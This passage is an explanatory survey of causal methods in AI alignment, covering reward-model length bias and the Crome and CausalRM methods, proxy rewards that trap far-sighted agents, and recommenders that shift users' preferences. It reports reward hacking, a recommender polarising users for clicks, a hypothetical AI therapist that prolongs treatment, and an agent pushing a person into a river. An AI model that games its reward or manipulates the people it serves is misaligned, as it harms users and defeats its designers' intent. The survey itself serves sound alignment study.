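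The same methods would work with a different target. A company could ask a random sample of users six months later whether they were glad they had spent the time or money, and build a surrogate index to predict the answers. The company would need long experiments that measured those answers too, because early signs of satisfaction can mislead just as early clicks can.

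## How can training separate causes from mere correlates?

A company that surveys its users six months later still has to find out whether its own choices caused their answers. It can find out by running an experiment that assigns users to different treatments at random. A learning system can do the same continuously on a small scale through randomised exploration, in which it sometimes chooses an action at random and learns from the result.

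The hospital records described earlier show why this helps. Doctors treated 80% of severe cases but only 20% of mild ones, which made the treatment look harmful. Suppose a coin toss had decided instead, so that 50 severe and 50 mild patients got the treatment and the same numbers did not. At the recovery rates in the records, 25 severe and 45 mild patients would recover with treatment, or 70%. Without it, 15 severe and 40 mild patients would recover, or 55%. Comparing the two groups now gives the true effect, even without data on severity.

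In the causal graph, severity no longer points to treatment:

coin → treatment → recovery ← severity

Assigning treatment by coin flip also removes the influence of everything else that might sway a doctor, such as a patient's age or an unrecorded hunch. Nothing then influences both treatment and recovery, so P(recovery | treated) equals P(recovery | do(treat)).

Exploration gives some people the worse option so that the system can learn. It also identifies only the effects that the system measures. If a service sends notifications at random but records only the next day's visits, it does not learn whether people later switch notifications off.

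### Reweighting records that nobody randomised

Hospitals can't always assign treatments at random, but they can sometimes work out from ordinary records what a randomized trial would have shown. One method is adjustment, the earlier calculation that weighted the recovery rates of severe and mild patients by each group's share of all the hospital's patients.

Inverse propensity weighting reaches the same result in a different way. A patient's propensity is the probability that they would get the treatment they got. Dividing each patient's recovery by this probability gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their condition. Mild patients had a 20% chance of treatment, so each treated mild patient counts as five.

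| Patients | Recoveries | Probability of what they got | Weighted recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, severe | 40 | 0.8 | 50 |
| Treated, mild | 18 | 0.2 | 90 |
| Untreated, severe | 6 | 0.2 | 30 |
| Untreated, mild | 64 | 0.8 | 80 |

The treated patients now stand for 140 recoveries among all 200 patients, or 70%, and the untreated ones for 110, or 55%.

Adjustment needs good estimates of the outcomes, whereas weighting needs good estimates of how likely each person was to choose the treatment. Weighting therefore suits a recommender system that chooses partly at random and logs the probability of each choice, because the logged probabilities are exact.

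Both methods rest on assumptions that *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) sets out for human ratings of chatbot answers. The recorded outcome must be the result of the option the person received, there must be no unmeasured confounders, and every option must have some chance of occurring for every kind of person.

The results of weighting do not reveal when a confounder is missing. If the hospital had never recorded severity, every patient would seem to have had a 50% chance of treatment. Weighting would then count each recovery twice and return the misleading raw rates of 58% and 70%.

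Weighting can't make up for missing cases if doctors never try an option on some group. If they try it rarely, the estimate is right on average but very noisy. When patients get the treatment with probability p and a share r of those treated recover, the weighted outcome of one patient has a variance of r/p − r². For mild patients, r is 0.9. The last column gives the number of mild patients' records needed to bring the typical chance error down to 5 percentage points.

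| Chance of treatment | Weight of a treated patient | Variance | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.99 | 396 |
| 20% | 5 | 3.69 | 1,476 |
| 1% | 100 | 89.19 | 35,676 |

If mild patients had a 1% chance of treatment, the hospital would have about one treated mild patient. The estimated recovery rate under treatment would be 75% if that person recovered and 25% if not. Engineers often cap the weights to avoid such swings, but capping this patient's weight of 100 at 10 would make the mild patients count for a tenth of what they should. Exploration is a better safeguard, because a system that gives every option at least a 5% chance never produces a weight above 20.

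The noise also grows with the number of decisions. If each step of a ten-decision plan had a 50% chance of being chosen in the records, an analyst judging the plan from those records must give every matching record a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. For 20 decisions, the weight is over a million.

### How length becomes a sign of quality

Reward models learn from ratings that nobody designed as an experiment on length, tone or accuracy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used answer length to explain how causal Goodhart could arise here. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better:

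length ← informativeness → quality

A reward model trained on rated answers may learn to score length. The language model can then earn a higher score by adding words without adding information. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this error in Pearl's notation. The reward model has learned how ratings correlate with an answer's surface features, but training requires an estimate of the effect of giving the answer, P(Y | do(answer)).

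The experiments of Gao and colleagues became a standard reference on reward hacking, although they say less about causes than this example suggests. A large reward model stood in for human judgement and supplied the "gold" score, and smaller reward models learned to imitate it. As the researchers optimised against a smaller model, the gold score first rose and then fell. When they picked the best of n answers, it followed the curve

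gold score = d × (α − βd)

where d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the original model's, and α and β are constants for each reward model. The score peaks at d = α/2β. Gao and colleagues expected causal Goodhart to show up mainly as a smaller gain than the reward model promised. They attributed the eventual fall mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which answers become unlike anything in the reward model's training data. (Causal Goodhart could also produce a fall if the padding itself made answers worse.)

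Propensity weighting is hard to apply to text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that most answers occur only once in the data and often have only one rater, so there is no group of people who saw the same answer. A model has to generalise from features that many answers share.

When a language model randomly generates two answers to the same prompt, comparing them resembles a randomised trial of whole answers, rather than of separate features such as length and accuracy. A trial of a pill with two ingredients shows whether the pill works, but not which ingredient is responsible. Likewise, a rater's preference for a long, accurate answer doesn't show whether the rater cared about its length.

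*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) divides the causal remedies into those that weaken the influence of spurious attributes and those that strengthen the influence of causal ones. A spurious attribute goes with good ratings but doesn't make an answer better. The three methods below all build on the usual training loss for reward models, in which σ converts a gap between scores into a probability:

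preference loss = −log σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer)

### Penalising a named attribute

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, start from the idea that an ideal reward model would give an answer the same score if it were longer but otherwise the same. Training on this directly would require pairs of answers that differ only in length, which are very hard to write. The researchers instead train the model to make its scores statistically independent of length, a consequence of this ideal that they derive from their causal graph.

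Their method sorts answers into bins by length and penalises any difference between the bins' scores:

loss = preference loss + λ × Σ MMD(scores in one bin, scores in another)

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero if they are identical. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. A conditional version compares preferred answers only with preferred answers, and rejected ones only with rejected ones.

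In one test, the researchers planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. They then trained the language model Llama-3 8B against each reward model and sampled 50 answers to every test prompt. All 50 answers contained the phrase on 93% of prompts with the standard reward model, 63% with the basic penalty and 20% with the conditional one. But the users in these prompts had suggested the correct answer, so the test measured overuse of a phrase rather than agreement with mistakes.

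The penalty also worked on other attributes. On reviews selected so that every positive one mentioned a certain topic, it made the model less likely to treat that topic as a sign of approval. But on film reviews, the conditional version also cut accuracy from about 74% to about 60%, while the basic version raised it to 88%. Neither version was consistently best, and Wang and colleagues leave the trade-off between them to future work.

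A reward model can also satisfy independence while still using length. For example, it could give higher scores to long answers about cooking and to short answers about law, if the two effects cancelled out within each bin.

The basic penalty can also cause the opposite error, pushing a reward model away from correct scores. Suppose 80% of long answers are informative but only 40% of short ones are. A perfect reward model that gave 1 point for informativeness and ignored length would average 0.8 on long answers and 0.4 on short ones, and the penalty would push it away from those scores. The conditional version should reduce this problem because it compares answers that raters judged similarly.

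### Rewriting answers one attribute at a time

A designer may not know every spurious attribute a reward model could pick up, so *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) starts from the causal ones. In its method, Crome, a language model lists what makes an answer to a given question good, such as factual accuracy or relevance. The model then rewrites existing answers to improve or worsen one of these attributes while changing as little else as possible. Each rewrite and its original form a new training pair, with the better answer labeled as preferred.

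Crome also needs pairs that teach the reward model what to ignore. It makes them by attaching two existing answers to an unrelated question and labelling the result a tie. Take a long answer with headings and a short plain one, both about boiling an egg. As answers to a question about the capital of Peru, both are useless, so any gap between their scores must come from something other than relevance, such as length or layout. For these pairs, the loss is

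tie loss = −½ × [log σ(gap) + log σ(−gap)]

This loss term is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. Training adds it to the preference loss on the original and rewritten pairs.

The tie label is sometimes wrong, since an insulting answer is worse than a polite one whatever the question. This doesn't seem to have hurt Crome much, since some of its largest gains were on safety questions.

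The main test was RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. The table shows results for the version of the reward model based on Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that also adds answers to other questions but doesn't rewrite individual attributes.

| Reward model | All questions | Safety | Reasoning | Hard chat questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
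| Standard | 81.2% | 77.5% | 85.9% | 63.6% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 74.7% | 87.3% | 71.1% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 87.1% | 94.4% | 72.3% |

The advantage over RRM on hard chat questions disappeared in several other versions. Crome also performed better when testers paraphrased answers or added irrelevant text, though its training included no such changes. When each reward model picked the best of 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 45% of cases and the standard model's in 22%, with ties in the rest.

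Srivastava and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, the error in the learned reward grows only slowly with the number of spurious attributes. The proof assumes perfect rewrites and spurious attributes that don't change when a causal one does. Real rewrites often violate the second assumption, because a more complete answer is usually longer. The unrelated questions help here because, with them, the reward model also trains on rewritten pairs in which the extra length isn't rewarded.

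Crome depends on the language model's standard of quality. If that model favors thoroughness and pads answers to achieve it, its rewrites could teach the bias they are supposed to remove. The method worked almost as well with a weaker rewriting model, so it doesn't seem to need the strongest one. It does need several language model calls for every original example, which takes a lot of compute on large datasets.

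### Splitting the representation

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, January 2026) describes a method called CausalRM. It takes the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a prompt and its answer, and trains a network to compress that list into a "causal" part of 128 numbers and a "non-causal" part of 512. Only the causal part feeds into the score. Nobody has to name causal or non-causal attributes.

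A second predictor tries to guess from the non-causal part which answer people preferred. It learns to guess well, while the rest of the network learns to make it fail. The whole objective is

loss = L_pref + 0.001 × (L_causal + L_non-causal + L_rec) − 0.05 × L_adv

L_pref is the preference loss, calculated from the causal part. L_causal and L_non-causal penalise each part for carrying too much information, and L_rec penalises the two together for losing information about the original representation. L_adv is the second predictor's error, which has a minus sign because the network is trained to increase it. The training data are ordinary preference pairs.

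The strongest evidence for the method comes from an intervention. The researchers took solutions to mathematics problems and changed only the final answer, from right to wrong. CausalRM's score fell in 86% of cases and the standard model's in 65%. Changing wrong answers to right ones gave almost the same figures. CausalRM's average score also varied much less with the length of a solution. (The other reward models tended to penalise long solutions here, so length bias doesn't always favour long answers.)

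In another test, Yang and colleagues added a stock opening phrase to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. On a test set where the phrase was uninformative, the standard reward model was 11.4 percentage points less accurate than when trained on clean data, while CausalRM was 1.7 points less accurate.

The objective doesn't make it obvious why this works. In the altered training data, the phrase predicts which answer people preferred, so the second predictor pushes it out of the non-causal part, where it belongs. Nothing in the loss identifies the phrase as spurious. The limit on the causal part may remove the phrase, but it could also remove a real sign of quality that predicts preferences equally well. Removing the second predictor did make CausalRM less robust, but these results don't show that the network has separated causes from correlates in general.

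The three methods need different knowledge before training starts.

| Method | What it needs to know | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Which attributes are spurious, and their value in every answer | The designers |
| Crome | Which attributes are causal, and how to change them one at a time | A language model |
| CausalRM | No attribute by name, but it assumes that the two kinds are separable | The design of the network |

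Yang and colleagues compared CausalRM with the MMD penalty after specifying which attribute the penalty should control. CausalRM was more accurate on unfamiliar mathematics problems (85.6% against 83.6%) and on the test with the stock phrase (70.6% against 67.1%). The penalty still has an advantage for a known fault that is easy to measure, such as length, because designers can see exactly what it controls.

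### What preference data cannot settle

If every long answer in a dataset is informative and every short one is not, a reward model that scores length fits the data as well as one that scores informativeness. As with the hospital records, choosing between them requires information from outside the data, such as a designer's judgement, a language model's general knowledge or an experiment.

Even a partial correlation causes problems. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built preference datasets in which the true reward was one-quarter truthfulness and three-quarters instruction-following. They varied how strongly the two were correlated in training, then tested the reward models on new answers, including some in which the two were negatively correlated.

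| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The first column of results hardly changes, so an ordinary test would not reveal the problem. The correlation was 0.63 in the full public dataset the researchers used. With enough data, a model could in principle still separate the two attributes, because some answers had one without the other. The difficulty is that a few unusual cases have to provide most of the information, as with the rarely treated patients.

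Having people rate answers to their own prompts adds a confounder. A medical expert may ask technical questions and also like technical answers, but that doesn't show that other people would like them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated this with some raters who cared about helpfulness and others who cared about harmlessness. When each group wrote only its own kind of prompt, every reward model they tried had an accuracy below 55% on the other kind, where guessing gets 50%. A reward model designed using causal ideas did better once the groups' prompts overlapped, but it needed data on each rater's aim, which real datasets seldom include.

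Their main recommendation is to change how developers collect data. Developers could assign prompts and answers to raters at random, and deliberately generate answers that break up the usual combinations of traits, such as complete but brief ones.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that recovering causes from purely observational preference data is an open problem. They prove that a representation can recover the causal factors, up to a relabelling, under certain conditions. These conditions include that the data come from several environments in which the spurious factors vary enough, and that the learned causal part doesn't differ between environments. But CausalRM's objective doesn't use or compare environments, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a representation.

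Even a perfect experiment would leave a gap between ratings and the true goal. If raters prefer long answers for their length, then length causes higher ratings, and randomising length would confirm it. Wang and colleagues allow for this in their causal diagram with an arrow directly from the spurious attribute to the human's choice. Removing the attribute's influence then means overruling the raters, and no causal method can show when that is right.

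### Does a better reward model mean less reward hacking?

Most of the evidence for Crome concerns how reward models judge finished answers. Using a reward model to train a language model is a harder test, because training pushes the language model toward whatever raises the score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark can mislead if the benchmark's answers differ substantially from those the language model produces during training.

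*R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models that had similar scores on standard benchmarks by using each to train the same language model in the same way. The reward rose steadily in both runs. One language model kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions, while the other's performance collapsed.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that a reward model's accuracy on its newer benchmark was a good guide to how well the model picks the best of several answers. Accuracy was a less reliable guide to results in reinforcement learning, which could get much worse if the reward model came from a different family than the model being trained, even if the reward model scored highly on the benchmark. Crome's success at picking among 32 answers is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't show how well Crome would work in reinforcement learning.

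Yang and colleagues trained language models against their reward models and tested them on math problems, where the final answers could be checked. The table gives accuracy on problem sets outside the training data. GoalRM and InfoRM are earlier methods that also reshape the reward model's internal representation, but they don't separate causal from non-causal parts.

| Reward model | Accuracy of the reward model | Accuracy of the language model after training |
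|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 82.5% | 49.9% |
| GoalRM | 82.2% | 88.5% |
| CausalRM | 85.6% | 89.6% |

Before training with any of these reward models, the language model scored 80.0%. InfoRM was half a point less accurate than the standard reward model, but training with it sharply reduced the language model's score, largely because the model stopped putting its final answers in the required format. CausalRM gave the best result, and its predicted reward followed the same trend as the true accuracy throughout training. But GoalRM came within about a point of it, so most of the improvement over the standard reward model doesn't depend on the causal split.

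Open-ended conversation has no answer key, so Yang and colleagues used three other language models to compare replies. All three rated replies from the model trained with CausalRM above those from the model trained with the standard reward model. The judging models were themselves trained partly on human preferences, so they may share some of the biases that CausalRM targets.

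## Does a longer horizon make a flawed objective better or worse?

A longer horizon lets an agent account for the delayed effects of its actions, which helps if its reward measures the true goal. If the reward is slightly wrong, the agent also has more time to exploit the error. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly this can turn out with a three-state example.

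### Rewarding a step on the way

The agent starts in a common state, which pays 0. To reach the terminal state, which pays a large reward M, it must pass through an instrumental state, which costs 1 point. At each step, the agent chooses to move on or stay. Moving out of the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε, while moving on from the instrumental state always works. The terminal state always leads straight back to the common state:

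common → instrumental → terminal → common

Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1 in 100. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one in each of the others. It earns (−1 + 20)/102, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible long-run average. The worst is −1 per step, which an agent gets by staying in the instrumental state.

Suppose the designers give the instrumental state a reward of +1 instead of −1 to encourage progress. Staying there yields 1 per step, while going round the cycle yields an average of only (1 + 20)/102, or about 0.21. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward therefore stays in the instrumental state forever, and its true reward is −1 per step. Any proxy reward above about 0.2 for that state would have the same effect.

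The designers mistook a means for an end. The instrumental state has a low reward but a high value, because a large reward comes next. Marklund and colleagues measure value by adding up how far future rewards exceed or fall short of the best long-run average. The table sets the value of the common state to 0.

| State | True reward | Value | 90% reward, 10% value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
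| Instrumental | −1 | 18.6 | 1.0 |
| Terminal | 20 | 19.8 | 20.0 |

The last column is almost exactly the flawed proxy. In general, a proxy conflates reward and value to degree β if

c × proxy + k = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

for some β above 0 and up to 1. The constants c (which must be positive) and k are there because rescaling all the rewards, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which policy is best.

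With these numbers, a β of about 6% is enough to trap the agent. Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example, for any degree of conflation β, however small, the agent ends up with −1 per step if M is large enough and ε small enough. A larger M raises the value of the instrumental state, and so its proxy reward, while a smaller ε makes visits to the terminal state rarer.

### How far ahead must the agent look to go wrong?

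The theorem is about an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that counts only the reward of the next state does the opposite. With the flawed proxy, it leaves the common state for a small chance of +1, then leaves the instrumental state for a reward of 20 instead of 1. With the true reward, it never leaves the common state, because trying to leave immediately brings only a small chance of losing a point.

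| Agent's horizon | With the true reward | With the flawed proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Next state only (γ = 0) | 0 per step | 0.19 per step |
| 10 steps (γ = 0.9) | 0.19 per step | 0.19 per step |
| 100 steps (γ = 0.99) | 0.19 per step | −1 per step |

The right reward therefore depends on the horizon. A short-sighted agent ignores later consequences, so the reward for each action has to account for them. A far-sighted agent already counts later rewards. If the reward for each action also includes expected future success, the agent can be rewarded for the same success at every step without ever reaching it.

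Either reward works over a wide middle range of γ. With the true reward, the agent starts to seek the terminal state once γ exceeds 0.05, and with the proxy it gets stuck only once γ exceeds about 0.96, a horizon of roughly 24 steps. This range almost disappears if the designers use value itself as the reward. That reward is ideal for an agent that looks one step ahead, since moving to the highest-value state is always the best choice here, but with γ above about 0.06 the agent stays in the instrumental state.

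### Why people's choices produce this error

Designers sometimes reward progress on purpose, because an agent learns slowly when rewards are rare. The same error can arise when an agent learns its reward from people. In the usual method, people compare two short clips of behaviour, and the learning algorithm assumes that they prefer the clip with the higher total reward. But people also consider what is likely to happen next. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a chess player who cares only about winning. The player prefers a clip in which their side captures the queen, because that usually helps them win, but the algorithm may treat capturing queens as a goal in itself.

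In the simplest case, both clips start in the same state and last one step. The reward of the starting state is the same for both, so the person's choice depends only on the value of the states where the clips end. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons that link all the states, the standard method learns value plus a constant as its reward, so collecting more comparisons does not correct the error.

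In the three-state example, this gives the instrumental state a reward of 18.6 relative to the common state. If people judge value correctly, an agent that maximises the long-run average of the learned reward gets −1 per step for any M above about 1.01. The terminal state is worth seeking only if M is above 1, so the method fails in nearly every such case. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value, but even a small share of value can be enough to cause the same failure.

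Marklund and Van Roy propose learning two functions at once, one for rewards and one for what people expect to follow:

score of a clip = rewards during the clip + expected value of its final state

Only the first function then serves as the agent's reward. The researchers tested this on a five-by-five grid with two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner. One wrongly believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. The two therefore often preferred different clips, but the method recovered the same reward from both.

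Reducing the typical error to 0.1, on a reward scale of 0 to 1, took about 15,000 comparisons. The same relative error would be about 2 points in the three-state example, which is more than enough to trap the agent if it raises the reward of the instrumental state. Showing the simulated people clips that end in the same state made learning faster, because their expectations about the future then cancel out. These simulated people followed exactly the choice rule that the method assumes, which real people may not do.

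### Rewards that work at any horizon

A different account of people's choices leads to a less worrying conclusion. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, suggest that people judge clips by how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. If so, the standard method learns the optimal advantage, which is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for any other. In the three-state example, moving on scores 0, staying in the common state scores −0.19 and staying in the instrumental state scores −1.19.

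When the reward is the optimal advantage, the best possible total is 0, so an agent can't build up a high score by lingering, and the optimal policy is the same for every γ. The advantage reflects changes in the agent's prospects, whereas using value as the reward rewards the agent repeatedly for having good prospects. A 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm shows why this matters. They rewarded a simulated cyclist for getting closer to a goal, and it learned to ride in circles around the goal. Penalizing it for moving away by as much as they rewarded it for moving closer would have left it nothing to gain from circling.

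The two accounts can predict the same choices. If both clips start in the same state and actions have deterministic results, the shortfall from the best behaviour differs from Marklund and Van Roy's score only by the value of the starting state, which cancels when the clips are compared. The form of the reward model then determines what the agent learns. A model that scores actions in context can learn the advantage, but a model that scores only states has to use value to fit the same choices.

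Learned advantages contain errors, and these can matter more over a long horizon. If the advantages in a loop of actions add up to slightly more than 0, a far-sighted agent can repeat the loop forever and never finish its task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent may finish as soon as it can, even when it should carry on. Knox and colleagues compared a far-sighted agent with one that took the action with the highest learned advantage at each step, in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and the loop totals correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them.

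Knox and colleagues also point out that developers have trained chatbots as if each reply were a separate task, which amounts to setting γ to 0. A person who rates a reply may already consider where the conversation is heading, and with γ at 0, only the rating can reflect this. Non-myopic approval deliberately uses such forecasts. If a developer used a reward model based on these ratings to train a chatbot over whole conversations, the chatbot might score well by seeming close to a solution at every turn.

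### From video games to long coding tasks

According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is vulnerable when states with a high reward are hard to revisit and some state with a high value but a below-average reward is easy to revisit. Their proof that the agent gets stuck covers only the three-state example, but they point to a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues in which agents played Atari games using learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there, apparently because the learned reward was high wherever people expected success to follow.

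A hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder has both features too. Therapists often ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer periods. An AI that learned from therapists' choices might get a reward for each short success. A cured patient stops coming, so the AI could collect more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues expect that a well-meaning company would notice and correct this, but the AI might then settle on another intermediate step.

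Evidence from current coding agents is less direct because it concerns the length of tasks, not how far ahead training counts rewards. *SpecBench* (2026) measures reward hacking on programming tasks of different sizes. The worst gap was 21 percentage points on tasks below 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks above 25,000. Longer tasks offer more opportunities for reward hacking. More capable models had smaller gaps.

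That last result doesn't settle what would happen with much stronger optimisers. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study rewards that designers fix in advance and depend only on outcomes. They prove that a sufficiently capable agent does worse than an untrained one unless the designers supply an enormous amount of information about what they want. An agent that has to stay close to harmless default behaviour can do better than the default even if the designers supply very little. The proof of the first result assumes that information about one outcome reveals nothing about other outcomes, or reveals something only about those in the same group of similar outcomes. Neither result is about the horizon itself, but a longer horizon can make an agent more capable by giving it more plans to choose from.

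### Recommenders that change what people want

A longer horizon can also make a flawed reward worse in recommender systems. A system rewarded when people like its recommendations can find better items or change people's tastes so that they are easier to satisfy. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, representing users' preferences as directions on a circle. Engagement was high when an item pointed the same way as the user's preferences. In some parts of the circle, users chose more consistently, which made them easier to satisfy. Users also drifted towards preferences they expected the system to satisfy.

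A real platform records what it showed people and what they chose, but not what they wanted. The researchers trained a model to estimate each user's preferences from those records. The model predicts each choice from its estimate and an assumed rule for how people choose, and training adjusts the model until its predictions match the real choices. To preview a new recommender, the researchers have it recommend items to the model. The model picks one, updates its estimate of the user's preferences and receives the next recommendations.

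They then trained recommenders with a penalty for changing users' preferences. The training objective gave equal weight to current engagement, fit with the user's original preferences, and fit with the preferences the user would have developed by seeing random items. The table shows the results when the researchers used the simulated users' true preferences for both training and evaluation.

| System | Score by current preferences | By original preferences | By preferences after random items |
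|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The longer horizon made the objective more harmful without the penalty and more useful with it. Without the penalty, it raised engagement by shifting people toward preferences that were easier to satisfy, and the recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by people's original preferences. With the penalty, it lowered current engagement somewhat but improved the scores by both of the other standards.

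A platform would have to rely on estimated preferences. When the researchers trained and evaluated the far-sighted systems with their learned model, the model still ranked them correctly. But its errors favoured the system without a penalty, which changed people more. It estimated that system's combined score at 7.17, more than twice the true figure of 3.36, while its estimate for the penalised system was close (15.15 against 15.52).

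Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a far-sighted system would gain by changing users' preferences, so the results don't show how often this happens on real platforms. The penalised system did well, but it was judged by the same standards it was trained on. Those standards may be wrong, since people can have good reasons to change their tastes.

### Which preferences should count?

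*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) examines the effect of a longer horizon using a hypothetical user, Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If an AI shows him some anyway, it loses 100 points, but Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist and the AI gains 100 points each time it shows him more. Changing Bob therefore raises the AI's total score if its horizon is three steps or longer. The researchers prove a general version for a simple setting with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change. If the new preferences allow a higher average reward, a system that scores each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment will cause the change once its horizon is long enough.

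A longer horizon can also discourage harmful influence when the harm eventually lowers the reward. Examples are clickbait that makes users distrust a system and the earlier recommendations that drove users away. Changing Bob raises the reward, so a longer horizon only strengthens the incentive to change him.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find problems with all of them. Two restrict the system directly, one by forbidding any influence on preferences and the other by cutting the horizon to a single step. The remaining six differ in whose judgement counts.

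| Preferences that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The system gains by making the person easier to satisfy |
| Those the person ends up with | The system can ignore every earlier objection |
| Those the person started with | The system may stop the person from changing their mind |
| Those the person would have developed without the system | The system can't help the person to develop better ones |
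| A set that the designers consider correct | The designers have to decide what is good for the person |
| All those the person could come to have | The system may not be able to do anything |

Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to the second row, because raters judge an answer after it may have persuaded them. The third row has a further problem, though it looks safer. They illustrate it with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A far-sighted assistant that serves his original preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

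Under the last objective in the table, the system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. This would allow a tutor to change what a student enjoys, provided the student would approve both before and after the change. In Bob's case, it allows only inaction. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system has no unambiguously good actions available, its designers should reconsider whether to build it.

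## Can keeping a system short-sighted make it safer?

Bob, the user who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, would have little to fear from an AI that counted only its next reward, because the later gains from changing his mind wouldn't count. The basic argument for short-sighted training is that a system has no reason to bring about an effect if training never gives it credit for that effect. This applies even to harmful plans that no designer has thought of, whereas a penalty works only against behaviour that designers can describe or recognise.

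A short-sighted system also ignores later effects that people do want. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to exclude only some of a system's long-term influence from its score, or to rely on people to anticipate the later effects.

### What would a system gain by influencing?

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, study this with causal influence diagrams. These are causal graphs that mark two special kinds of variable: the system's decisions, and the utilities, which add up to its score. All other variables describe the environment. One of their examples is a recommender that chooses posts to get clicks:

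posts → clicks

posts → opinions → clicks

A recommender system decides which posts to show, and its utility is the clicks they get. It can get clicks by showing people what already interests them, or by changing their opinions so that they click more. Its designers want it to do only the first.

Suppose polarising posts make a user's opinions polarised, while ordinary posts leave them alone, and users click at these invented rates.

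| | User with original opinions | User with polarised opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posts | 50% | 50% |
| Polarising posts | 30% | 70% |

The recommender does best by showing polarising posts, which get a 70% click rate once they have changed the user's opinions. To test whether it has a control incentive over those opinions, we keep this decision but set the opinions to what they would have been after a different one. If the expected score changes, the recommender has the incentive. Here the click rate would fall from 70% to 30%, so the recommender gains by influencing opinions.

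Everitt and colleagues prove that the graph alone can rule out such incentives. A control incentive is possible only if arrows lead from the decision to the variable and from there to a utility. If such a path exists, whether there is an incentive depends on the numbers. For example, if polarised users clicked on polarising posts only 30% of the time, the recommender would gain nothing by polarising anyone. An earlier paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), explains why the path must start at the decision. Rain might bring in more clicks, but a recommender can't make it rain, so saying it has an incentive to control the weather wouldn't help predict its behaviour.

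Designers can break the causal path from a system's actions to its score in two places. Short-sighted training leaves later rewards out of the score, so the system's effects on them no longer count. Designers can instead keep those rewards but ignore any influence that passes through a particular variable.

### Leaving out influence through opinions

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) takes the second approach. Its method scores each decision as if the protected variable had developed as it would have after some default decision. If ordinary posts are the default, the recommender scores polarising posts by how often a user with the original opinions would click on them. Polarising posts then score 30% and ordinary posts 50%, so the recommender chooses ordinary posts.

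They intend the method for what they call delicate variables, which are easy to influence harmfully and hard to write a reward for. Political opinions are an example, since few people would trust a company to specify the right ones, and the method doesn't require anyone to. It only stops the system from gaining by changing people's opinions, whereas Carroll and colleagues' recommender penalised the changes themselves.

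In one example, an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10. Under a path-specific objective that treats the person as still on the path, pushing gains nothing, so the agent takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, however, the agent takes the short route. When this agent acted at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short route, which raised its average reward to 1.43.

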